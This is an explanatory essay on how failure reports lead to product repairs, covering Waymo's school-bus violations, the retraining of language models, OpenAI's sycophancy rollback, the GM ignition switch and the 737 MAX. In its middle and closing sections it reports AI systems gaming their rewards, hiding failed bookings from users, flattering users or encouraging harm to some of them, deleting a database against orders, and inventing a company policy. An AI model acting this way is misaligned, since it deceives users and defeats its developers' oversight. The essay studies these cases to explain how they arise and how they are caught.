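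The school district in Austin, Texas, had its own records because all 519 of its buses carry cameras that film passing cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a letter that November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five occurred after Waymo said on 5 November that software updates were in place, though some of those may have involved cars still waiting for the update. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

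In December, Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses. The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. A test that short could not have ruled out occasional failures. Even with one encounter a minute and no failures, it would have provided only 240 trials, which puts the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure per encounter at about 1.25%.

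One later violation had a different cause from the fault Waymo had repaired. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had its signals on. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigator, found that the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human-driven cars also passed the bus. Anyone checking only for the fault in the recall report would have counted this case as unrelated, though the children faced the same danger.

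The district's figures suggest that the improvement came late:

| Date | Total for the school year |
|---|---|
| 20 November 2025 | 19 violations |
| Mid-January 2026 | 24 violations |
| Early March 2026 | 25 tickets |

Holidays took up about three of the eight weeks between the first two dates, so the cars were still committing about one violation per school week. That is too close to the earlier rate of 1.5 to show that the November update had helped. In the next seven weeks the total rose by only one, compared with about ten at the earlier rate. The Texas Tribune (2026), which reported the 25 tickets, also says that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals. This may have helped more than the original repair. Waymo may also have driven less near the buses, and nobody outside the company knows how often its cars met one.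 Without that figure, we also can't say whether Waymo's cars did better or worse than human drivers, who account for nearly all of the 7,000 or so illegal passes in the district each year.

An assistant chief of the district's police told the Tribune that human drivers seldom reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket gives a human driver a reason to be careful at every bus, whereas Waymo's engineers had to find and correct each cause of the violations. But a correction could then reach the whole fleet within days.

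In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had been adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. The failures therefore continued, but the update may still have reduced them. The year since the update is several times as long as the period between the faulty release and the repair, so most incidents could fall in it even if the rate had dropped. NHTSA has not published the number of incidents, and opening an inquiry does not mean it has found that the repair failed. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a violation leads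 to a citation only if a camera or a police officer sees the car.

### Why retraining is an uncertain repair

Waymo's engineers could at least describe the rule they had changed. Retraining a language model adjusts a huge number of weights, the numbers that together produce all its answers, and engineers usually cannot identify which ones caused a particular mistake.

Suppose lawyers report 200 answers in which a model invented court cases about tenancy law, and the developer trains the model on corrected answers. The corrections show the model what to write but not why the old answers were wrong. It might learn to name a case only when it has good grounds to think the case exists, as the developer wants. It might instead learn to avoid naming any cases in answers about tenancy, or simply memorise the 200 corrections. The model would answer the reported questions correctly in all three situations,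 but in the last two it would keep inventing cases about employment law.

Experiments have found this gap between an example and what should follow from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested methods for changing single facts in a language model. If an edit gives a man a new son, the model should also identify that son as the brother of the man's daughter. The methods often changed the stated fact but not the facts that followed from it.

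Retraining can also damage abilities that developers didn't mean to change, because the same weights serve many purposes. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that further training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ordinary, harmless instructions raised the share of dangerous requests it complied with from under 6% to over 30%. That model is old, and developers can reduce the effect by mixing safety examples into the training. But the experiment shows why a developer that has corrected a model's legal answers should also test whether it still refuses to help with a poisoning.

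A developer that wants to know whether retraining removed the cause should test the new model on:

- reports that it deliberately kept out of the training
- the same requests in other words, and in related subjects
- similar requests that the old model handled well, such as questions about real tenancy cases
- a broad range of unrelated tasks, including safety tests

The developer should give the model each request many times, since a single good answer may be luck. After release, it can randomly assign users to the old or new version in the same week and compare failures in a sample of conversations from each group. That way, changes in publicity or in what people ask about affect both groups equally. If the old version is dangerous, though, the developer may not be justified in leaving anyone on it.

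### Checking a repair in ChatGPT

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on one repair. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in mental distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three measures of the result. OpenAI estimated how often the model fell short of its guidelines in real use, automatically scored the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations of each kind, and asked clinicians to compare the new version with an older model, GPT-4o.

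| | Psychosis or mania | Self-harm or suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users showing possible signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in poor responses in real use | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Score on difficult conversations, before and after | 27% to 92% | 77% to 91% | 50% to 97% |
| Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

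All the measures show improvement, so the model probably did improve, but they differ on how much. On the automatic test for psychosis and mania, poor responses fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of almost 90%, but the estimated drop in real use was 65%. The clinicians' ratings showed even smaller reductions, though they compared the new version with a different model. The clinicians agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

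The automatic tests probably exaggerate the improvement. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says OpenAI built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases in which existing models did not yet respond ideally. A model's answers vary by chance, so selecting cases that went badly makes the old model look worse than it is, and a new model would score somewhat better even without any repair. OpenAI also used the same guidelines to teach the model and to grade it, so the scores cannot reveal a mistake in the guidelines.

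The figures from real use avoid the first of these problems but depend on finding very rare conversations. About one message in 10,000 shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the others would flag 90 correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so more than nine in ten flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and says that small differences in method can change its estimates considerably. It gave only the relative fall in poor responses, so outsiders can't calculate how many remain.

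The figures also don't show which change helped. Besides retraining the model, OpenAI moved some sensitive conversations to safer models, offered crisis hotlines more widely and added reminders to take breaks. If one of these changes later caused trouble, engineers would need to know which ones to keep.

OpenAI warned that its later measurements might not be comparable with these, and it has since changed its tests. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an OpenAI benchmark that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. OpenAI's safety report for two newer models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), covers that benchmark and cases that users had flagged, but neither set of results can extend the 2025 comparison.

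The best later evidence comes from Transluce, an independent research group. In August 2026 it published a test of 77 versions of AI models that several companies had released between May 2024 and July 2026. The group simulated more than 50,000 conversations with people in crisis, using anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about real conversations to make the simulations more realistic. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still sometimes struggled when suicide came up in role-play or creative writing, where the same danger is harder to recognise.

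## Using customer ratings to train AI models

A developer can have people investigate answers that customers rated thumbs-down, decide which were wrong, and retrain the model on corrected versions. The developer can also skip that review and train the model directly on the ratings. A thumbs-down then becomes part of the reward signal, the score that determines which responses the model learns to produce more often.

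An engineer's review matters most when the customer is mistaken. Suppose a chatbot correctly tells a man that he can't claim his dog's food as a business expense, and he presses thumbs-down. An engineer who reads the conversation will see that the answer was right and won't change the model. If the rating goes straight into the reward signal, training makes the model slightly less likely to give that answer again.

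### From a rating to a reward

Meta has described this kind of training in detail. Users of its chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, though only about one answer in 1,000 receives one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, explain how the company turned the hearts into a reward:

1. Engineers collected a million answers, each with the conversation before it and a label showing whether the user had given it a heart. They included extra answers with hearts, to bring the share up to 10%.
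2. They used these examples to train a reward model, which estimates the probability that an answer will receive a heart. It can score answers that no user has ever seen.
3. The chatbot's model wrote four answers to a prompt, and the reward model scored them.
4. Training adjusted the chatbot's model to make answers like the best one more likely.
5. The last two steps were repeated thousands of times with other prompts.

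Developers normally combine such a reward with others, for instance for helpfulness and safety, and choose how much weight each should have. Imagine that a customer asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for its expected rating, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If helpfulness has a weight of 1 and ratings have a weight of *w*, the totals are

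frank: 0.8 + 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9*w*

The flattering answer scores higher once the weight *w* exceeds 0.4. A developer that raises *w* above 0.4 therefore starts to reward flattery, perhaps without realising it.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

Something similar probably happened to GPT-4o, the ChatGPT model that users exposed in April 2025 as sycophantic, meaning that it flattered them and agreed with them even when it shouldn't. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from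 that of the other changes.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to some users and comparing their ratings and behaviour with those of people using the old one. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the new version.

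An average rating can hide a dangerous fault. Suppose an update raises approval from 80% to 82% in 99% of conversations, but in the other 1% the model encourages people to stop taking their medication. Overall approval would still rise to about 81% even if all of those people pressed thumbs-down, and in practice some of them would probably press thumbs-up.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

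User feedback had therefore helped to cause the fault, get it through the tests and reveal it. The ratings recorded only whether people liked an answer. When users posted examples in public, people whom the model had not flattered could judge whether the answers were any good.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give expert testers more weight, invite volunteers to try some versions early, and announce even small updates, but it did not promise to stop using ratings as a reward.

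### Training on simulated users

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such training could have much worse results. They started with a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated answers less likely, then used the new version in the next round.

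| Situation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user talks about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A user who goes ahead and enjoys it | To leave out the risks |
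| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In another experiment on the first situation, only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from information about their character and encouraged them, while still giving the other 98% sensible advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no worse than before training.

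Williams and colleagues told the simulated users how to react, so the experiment shows what training can do if some users react that way, but not how many do. The models were also small by current standards, although a larger one with 27 billion parameters gave similar results. A milder form of the problem later appeared in a real product, GPT-4o, and several research teams have since studied how real people rate flattery.

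### How people rate flattering answers

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they also rated the quality of their chatbot's answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again, according to the paper's 2025 draft.

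People also seem to give lower ratings to a chatbot that challenges them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model: a candid version instructed to judge claims on their merits, two versions instructed to be agreeable, and an ordinary version with no special instructions. Satisfaction averaged 3.76 out of 5 for the candid version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. In a separate test, simulated users kept pressing the model to accept wrong answers. The candid version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, and the most agreeable one 9%. The study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because it measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks. The candid version's tone may also partly explain its lower ratings.

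Extra flattery did not raise ratings above those of the ordinary version, which already agreed with users most of the time, and it can even lower them. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026), about 1,000 people rated replies to descriptions of conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to gushing. People trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies more than critical ones, but their trust fell when the flattery became obvious. A model trained on ratings might therefore learn polite agreement, which is harder to notice than lavish praise.

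Customer ratings may reveal harm that people already regret but miss harm they haven't recognised. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined over 500,000 rated conversations with Claude, looking for ones that could undermine people's own judgement, for instance by confirming a delusion or making personal decisions for them. These received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average conversation, as did those in which users had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average when users had followed the AI's advice and acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted. The comparison can't show how the same users would have rated a different answer.

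*Who's in Charge?* also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 prompts designed to provoke this kind of behaviour, selecting the answers the reward model scored highest did not much change how often the behaviour occurred. A more carefully designed reward can apparently avoid the bias in raw ratings without correcting the AI model's existing faults.

### What ratings have improved

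*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most earlier evidence linking this kind of training to sycophancy was observational and did not clearly separate the possible causes. Meta's work is more informative about cause because the company trained three versions of its chatbot that differed only in the weight on hearts. It tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users, although it measured hearts and tone rather than sycophancy.

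| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller gain is less certain, with a 95% range of about 1% to 19%. Hearts seem to reflect something users value, since people who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Meta could also use the reward model to spot an unpopular version before release, without training the chatbot on it. The model's scores for ten earlier versions closely matched the changes in hearts when users tried them (a correlation of 0.95).

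Training on the hearts that users gave made the chatbot more cheerful, and the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. It also led to reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. In some conversations, the version trained with the highest weight on hearts said "Bye!" turn after turn. Safety scores fell too, and the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

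Programming tools have a better source of feedback, because programmers can often test a suggestion immediately. Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the training with a simple reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

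0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore earns the most reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated but follows the same idea. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected fewer.

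Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can release a new version every five hours, after automatically testing it for serious deterioration. In an A/B test, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also found ways to game its reward. Cursor discarded examples in which the model called a software tool incorrectly, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting those calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

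Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to get an undeserved good score from real users than from a simulated test, because real users are trying to get something done. This is convincing for a broken tool call, which interrupts the work at once, but less so for a security hole that nobody notices for a year, because Cursor would count the edit that introduced it as successful when the code was kept.

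### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting the weight of ratings | Meta compared three weights with real users | Even the low weight reduced helpfulness |
| Expert review | OpenAI's testers noticed a problem before release | The company can overrule them |
| Separate tests for flattery | OpenAI promised them after the GPT-4o case | Standard tests missed harm aimed at a few users |
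| Delayed outcomes | GitHub and Cursor use them and report gains | They are hard to define for personal advice |

Limiting the weight on hearts has the most direct evidence, because Meta changed nothing else. Han and colleagues considered a weight of 0.1 a healthy balance, but goodbyes still nearly tripled at that weight. They suggest, but did not test, rewarding hearts only when an answer has already scored well for helpfulness.

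Human experts can't read every conversation used in training, so Williams and colleagues tried having another AI model remove the harmful ones. This often helped. In the booking experiment, however, the filtering stopped the model from lying about successful bookings but taught it to steer people away from booking, which was harder to detect. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

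Tests need to cover several kinds of flattery. Naveed and Fain's two agreeable versions both validated users in about 94% of answers, but the stronger one accepted users' assumptions 72% of the time and the milder one 59%. A test that measured only validation would have missed this difference. Developers also need to include vulnerable users in their tests, because a model may behave well with everyone else. Telling users about the problem is not enough, as the title of *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) indicates.

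Developers can correct a reward that is too easy to earn by also measuring later outcomes. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that the company first designed its programming assistant, Copilot, to get as many of its suggestions accepted as possible. It then realised that this could favour short, simple suggestions, so it also began to measure how much of the accepted code programmers kept. Programmers kept 20% more code with a new model, though GitHub had changed the training in other ways too. An early version also exploited its reward by filling the code with unnecessary comments, until GitHub penalised them.

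The easiest delayed outcome to measure for a chatbot is whether the customer comes back, but people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more inclined to return to the sycophantic version. A better measure for a travel assistant would be whether the booking exists. After giving advice about a family quarrel, the developer could ask people a month later how things had turned out, but anyone the chatbot had wrongly convinced that they were in the right might still give it a good rating.

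## What makes companies act on failure reports

A company may decide not to fix a failure even when it knows about it and could repair it. In 2004 and 2005, General Motors (GM) learned that some of its small cars could stall on the road because the ignition key turned too easily. Changing the key would have cost less than a dollar a car and made these stalls much rarer. GM rejected the change and did not recall the cars until 2014, after people had died.

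### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that customers can put pressure on a company by no longer buying from it, which he called exit, or by complaining, which he called voice. Exit reduces revenue but doesn't show managers what to repair. A complaint can, but managers may ignore it unless the customer could leave or embarrass them. Exit can also weaken voice, because the customers who care most about quality, and would have made the best complaints, are often the first to leave.

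Even in a competitive market, the loss of dissatisfied customers may not push a company to fix a fault. If every brand has the same fault, these customers move from one brand to another, and each company gains about as many as it loses.

Customers can do neither if they don't know something is wrong. Economists call a product an experience good if buyers can judge its quality by using it, and a credence good if they can't judge it even after using it. A kettle is an experience good, because its owner can see when it boils dry. An airbag is closer to a credence good, since most drivers never find out whether theirs would have opened.

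Market pressure therefore works best under four conditions:

1. The customer notices the failure.
2. The customer connects it with the product.
3. The customer can leave, or can complain in a way the company can't ignore.
4. The company bears much of the cost of the failure.

### Who pays for a failure

Aircraft engine contracts are a good test of the fourth condition, because airlines notice every failure whichever contract they have. Traditionally, an airline paid the engine maker for parts and labour whenever an engine needed repair, so the maker earned money from failures. Rolls-Royce also offers a contract called Power by the Hour, in which the airline pays a fee for each hour flown and Rolls-Royce covers the repairs.

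In *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (2012), Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues compared the two contracts using Rolls-Royce's records from July 2002 to July 2007. They examined 305 engines, owned by 48 customers, that had each needed at least one unplanned removal from an aircraft. Engines under hourly contracts averaged 6,575 flying hours per unplanned removal, about 9% more than the 6,016 hours for the other engines.

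But airlines choose their contracts, and an hourly contract works like insurance, so it should appeal most to airlines that strain their engines, and those engines would have started at a disadvantage. To correct for this, Guajardo and colleagues modeled contract choice and reliability with separate equations and allowed the unmeasured influences on the two to be related. After this correction, engines under hourly contracts were 25% to 40% more reliable. That estimate depends on the equations being right. The raw data show a much smaller difference, and among all 763 engines removed for any reason, about 40% had an unplanned removal under either contract.

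The results could mean that Rolls-Royce scheduled maintenance more often or that it did the work more thoroughly. Neither requires a better engine, but hourly payment also gives the maker a reason to design one. *How In-Service Experience Informs Design Modifications* (Jagtap, Johnson and colleagues, 2006) studied documents in which an engine maker's designers and service engineers listed 93 problems and the changes planned for the next generation of engines. Wear was the most common problem, followed by cracking and burning. Some of the problems were theoretical, and the documents give the expected benefits of the changes, not their results.

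Software makers have a different reason to repair faults after release. Suppose a repair takes £100,000 of engineers' time and makes the program worth £1 more to each customer. The repair is worth making for a million customers but not for 10,000, because sending out extra copies of it costs almost nothing. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) built a mathematical model of this reasoning in *Sell First, Fix Later*, but did not test it on real companies. In the model, a software company has an incentive to release a buggier product early and repair it once the market has grown. It releases more bugs than a comparable maker of physical goods but invests more in later support.

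This may not be bad for customers. In the model, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. That conclusion applies better to a word processor than to the Therac-25, because a later patch cannot reverse a radiation overdose.

### The General Motors ignition switch

The faulty switch let the key slip from "Run" to "Accessory" while the car was moving. The engine stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags stopped working.

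| Date | Who knew | What they knew | What stopped action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | The engineer in charge of the switch | It did not meet GM's specification | The engineer approved it anyway |
| 2004–05 | Engineers and several committees | Cars could stall while moving | They did not think this was a safety problem |
| 2007 | A state trooper, who informed the regulator | The switch had disabled the airbags in a fatal crash | The regulator saw no unusual number of complaints |
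| 2011–12 | GM investigators, and some supervisors and lawyers | Airbags were failing to open, and the switch could be the cause | Nobody treated it as urgent |
| 2013 | An expert working for a victim's lawyer | GM had secretly changed the switch in later cars | GM took ten more months to start a recall |

GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to investigate the delay. He told the US Senate that its engineers in 2004 and 2005 had not understood that turning the key to Accessory would disable the airbags (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). They therefore treated the stalls as a nuisance and debated whether each possible repair was worth its cost. In February 2005 GM warned its dealers, but not the public, about the stalls. The notice, reproduced in Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014), suggested that customers remove unnecessary items from their key chains.

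In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. Investigators later saw that accidents differed sharply between older and newer cars, but thought both had the same switch. The engineer also falsely told them that the switch had never changed. Thompson (2014) reports that GM's investigator misread accident data and missed deaths in the Saturn Ion, another model with the same fault.

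The regulator, NHTSA, could have intervened. Two outside investigations it commissioned reached the same conclusion as the state trooper's report on a Wisconsin crash that killed two teenage girls. PBS's *Safety agency mishandled GM recall, House panel says* reports that NHTSA rejected a proposal to investigate because complaints about the cars did not stand out from those about similar models. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Pattern’ of problems seen in GM cars, but regulators declined to act* (2014) reports that the agency twice declined to investigate, although one official had seen "a pattern". NHTSA should have given more weight to three investigations that agreed on the mechanism than to an ordinary complaint rate, especially as few drivers would have known why an airbag had not deployed.

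Lawsuits both helped and hindered action on failure reports. The victim's lawyer paid for the expert who took the switches apart and exposed the change. But Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* reports that GM kept many internal discussions secret for legal reasons, and that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings. At least one aircraft maker urged its engineers to keep discussing safety in writing despite the risk of litigation. Cosgrove (1994), in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, quotes the company's 1975 letter, which it periodically reissued.

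Accounts still differ on how far up the company knowledge of the switch went. Valukas found top executives did not know about it until December 2013, but MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes a victim's mother who doubted this. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015) says GM knew by spring 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, and took about 20 months to inform NHTSA, when the law allowed five days. For about a year of that time, dealers kept selling used cars that had the switch and that GM had certified as safe.

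GM had acknowledged 15 deaths by September 2015, while IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124 confirmed deaths. Customers did not leave in large numbers. GM's US sales rose 5.3% in 2014, the year of the recall, although the overall market grew slightly faster (Michigan Public, 2015). GM forfeited $900 million to settle the criminal case, whereas spending a dollar on each of the 2.6 million recalled cars would have cost less than $3 million. The engineers who rejected the cheaper key in 2005 did not foresee the penalty, because they did not think they were deciding about safety.

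### Recalling a product before being forced to

An order from a regulator can overcome this inertia, but may not make a company investigate its faults thoroughly. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) examined every recall by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States between 1966 and 1999. Voluntary recalls did more than forced ones to reduce the number of later forced recalls. The paper attributes this partly to shallower learning after forced recalls. Another possible reason is that companies that often recall cars voluntarily leave fewer recalls for a regulator to order.

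Financial markets can discourage companies from recalling products early. The University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* describes an analysis of 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013. One company's recall tended to set off a cluster of others, apparently because companies wait to avoid being the first in the news. The most trusted companies may have the most reason to wait, since *The Liability of Good Reputation* found that highly regarded carmakers suffered larger market penalties for their recalls. *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (Astvansh, Wang and Wei, 2022) found that news coverage influenced voluntary recalls for severe defects, but not forced recalls.

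### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. ASIS International explains that a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, a new flight-control feature, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not told airline pilots that MCAS existed. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight had survived the same fault, but their report left out some of the most important symptoms.

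The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that reminded pilots how to respond if the aircraft pushed its own nose down. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA finished analysing the remaining risk on 3 December and predicted up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody corrected the design. According to Gizmodo, this meant a crash every two or three years and about 2,900 deaths in total.

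Even the projection of 15 more crashes was optimistic. According to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within 10 seconds. If ten crews in 100 had failed instead of one, the same calculation would have given 150 crashes. Boeing had evidence against this assumption. The final report of the House Transportation Committee describes a simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

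The FAA did not ground the 737 Max after the first crash. It kept its analysis private, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), so airlines and passengers could not judge the risk for themselves. The head of the FAA later told Congress that the agency had believed the directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. Boeing was working on new software, and American pilots who met its managers in November complained that the company had not told them about MCAS. But airlines could not easily switch to another aircraft, and few passengers know which model they are boarding.

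On 10 March 2019 the same fault brought down an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, raising the total killed to 346. The FAA had assumed that each aircraft would fly for 30 to 45 years, and only about 350 were in service that winter. If the risk was the same in every year of flying, the FAA's estimate implied at most about a 1% chance of a crash in those 14 weeks. One unlikely crash doesn't prove the estimate wrong, but Lion Air's crash had also come early, only 17 months after the model entered service. Together, the two crashes suggest that the FAA had greatly underestimated the danger.

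The crashes and the grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, a large part of the total cost. The prospect of such a loss could have influenced its decisions in December 2018 only if its managers had expected another crash, but they expected pilots to prevent one.

Blaming the pilots can also keep an airline from finding deeper causes. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, studied 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They sorted the causes into 23 types and measured how varied each airline's causes had been over the previous three years. If an airline's causes were more varied by one standard deviation (a typical difference between airlines), it later had about 1.7 fewer accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four.

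An airline executive described two errors that had a common cause. A pilot took off without removing ice from the aircraft, and soon afterwards a mechanic at the same airline forgot to replace some engine covers. The airline looked for a connection and realised that both had been hurrying because it put so much emphasis on leaving on time. The largest airlines did not benefit in the same way from failures with varied causes, and seemed to learn more from the experience of the industry as a whole. Large organisations may find it harder to connect reports that reach different departments, as GM did.

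### How AI customers put pressure on developers

AI failures differ in how well they meet the four conditions.

| Failure | Does the customer notice? | Does the customer blame the AI? | Who suffers most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programming agent deletes a database | Yes, quickly | Usually | The customer |
| A programming agent writes code with a security hole | Perhaps not for years | Only after an investigation | The customer and its users |
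| An assistant leaves an allergy out of a medical record | Only if somebody checks | Perhaps not, since a member of staff signed the record | The patient |
| A chatbot flatters someone into a bad decision | Seldom | Seldom | That person, and often others |

The first kind has led to quick repairs. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor with a large following, reported publicly that Replit's AI agent had deleted his live database after he told it to make no changes. Replit's chief executive apologised within days, and the company began automatically separating live databases from test ones. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort, then restored it after customers complained in 2026.

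Losing customers can also make a company act quickly, though customers may leave for the wrong reason. In April 2025, some users of the programming tool Cursor were logged out when they changed computers. An AI system answering support emails invented a new company policy to explain the logouts, and several people cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor apologised, explained that no such policy existed, and began to label AI-written replies. The false answer came to light because customers disliked the policy. Most would have believed an invented policy they liked, such as a generous refund rule, until they asked for a refund.

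Customers can easily cancel a monthly chatbot subscription, but switching to another chatbot won't help if it has the same weakness. Companies that build an AI model into their own products have more leverage when they complain, because they spend more and can test several models on their own work. But they may find it harder to switch, since a new model can require new instructions and more testing.

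Business contracts don't always make the developer pay for mistakes. They commonly guarantee that the service will be available, but seldom that its answers will be right. Many developers also charge by the amount of text a model processes, so they can earn more when an agent makes a mistake and tries again than when it succeeds the first time. This resembles the old engine contracts, although a developer much less efficient than its competitors will lose customers.

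Some companies charge by results instead. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, charges 99 cents for each enquiry the agent resolves. This gives it a good reason to reduce obvious failures. But an enquiry can count as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, so Intercom may also be paid for a wrong answer that the customer believes. This kind of error is less likely for an engine maker paid for each hour an engine runs, because it is obvious when an engine has stopped.

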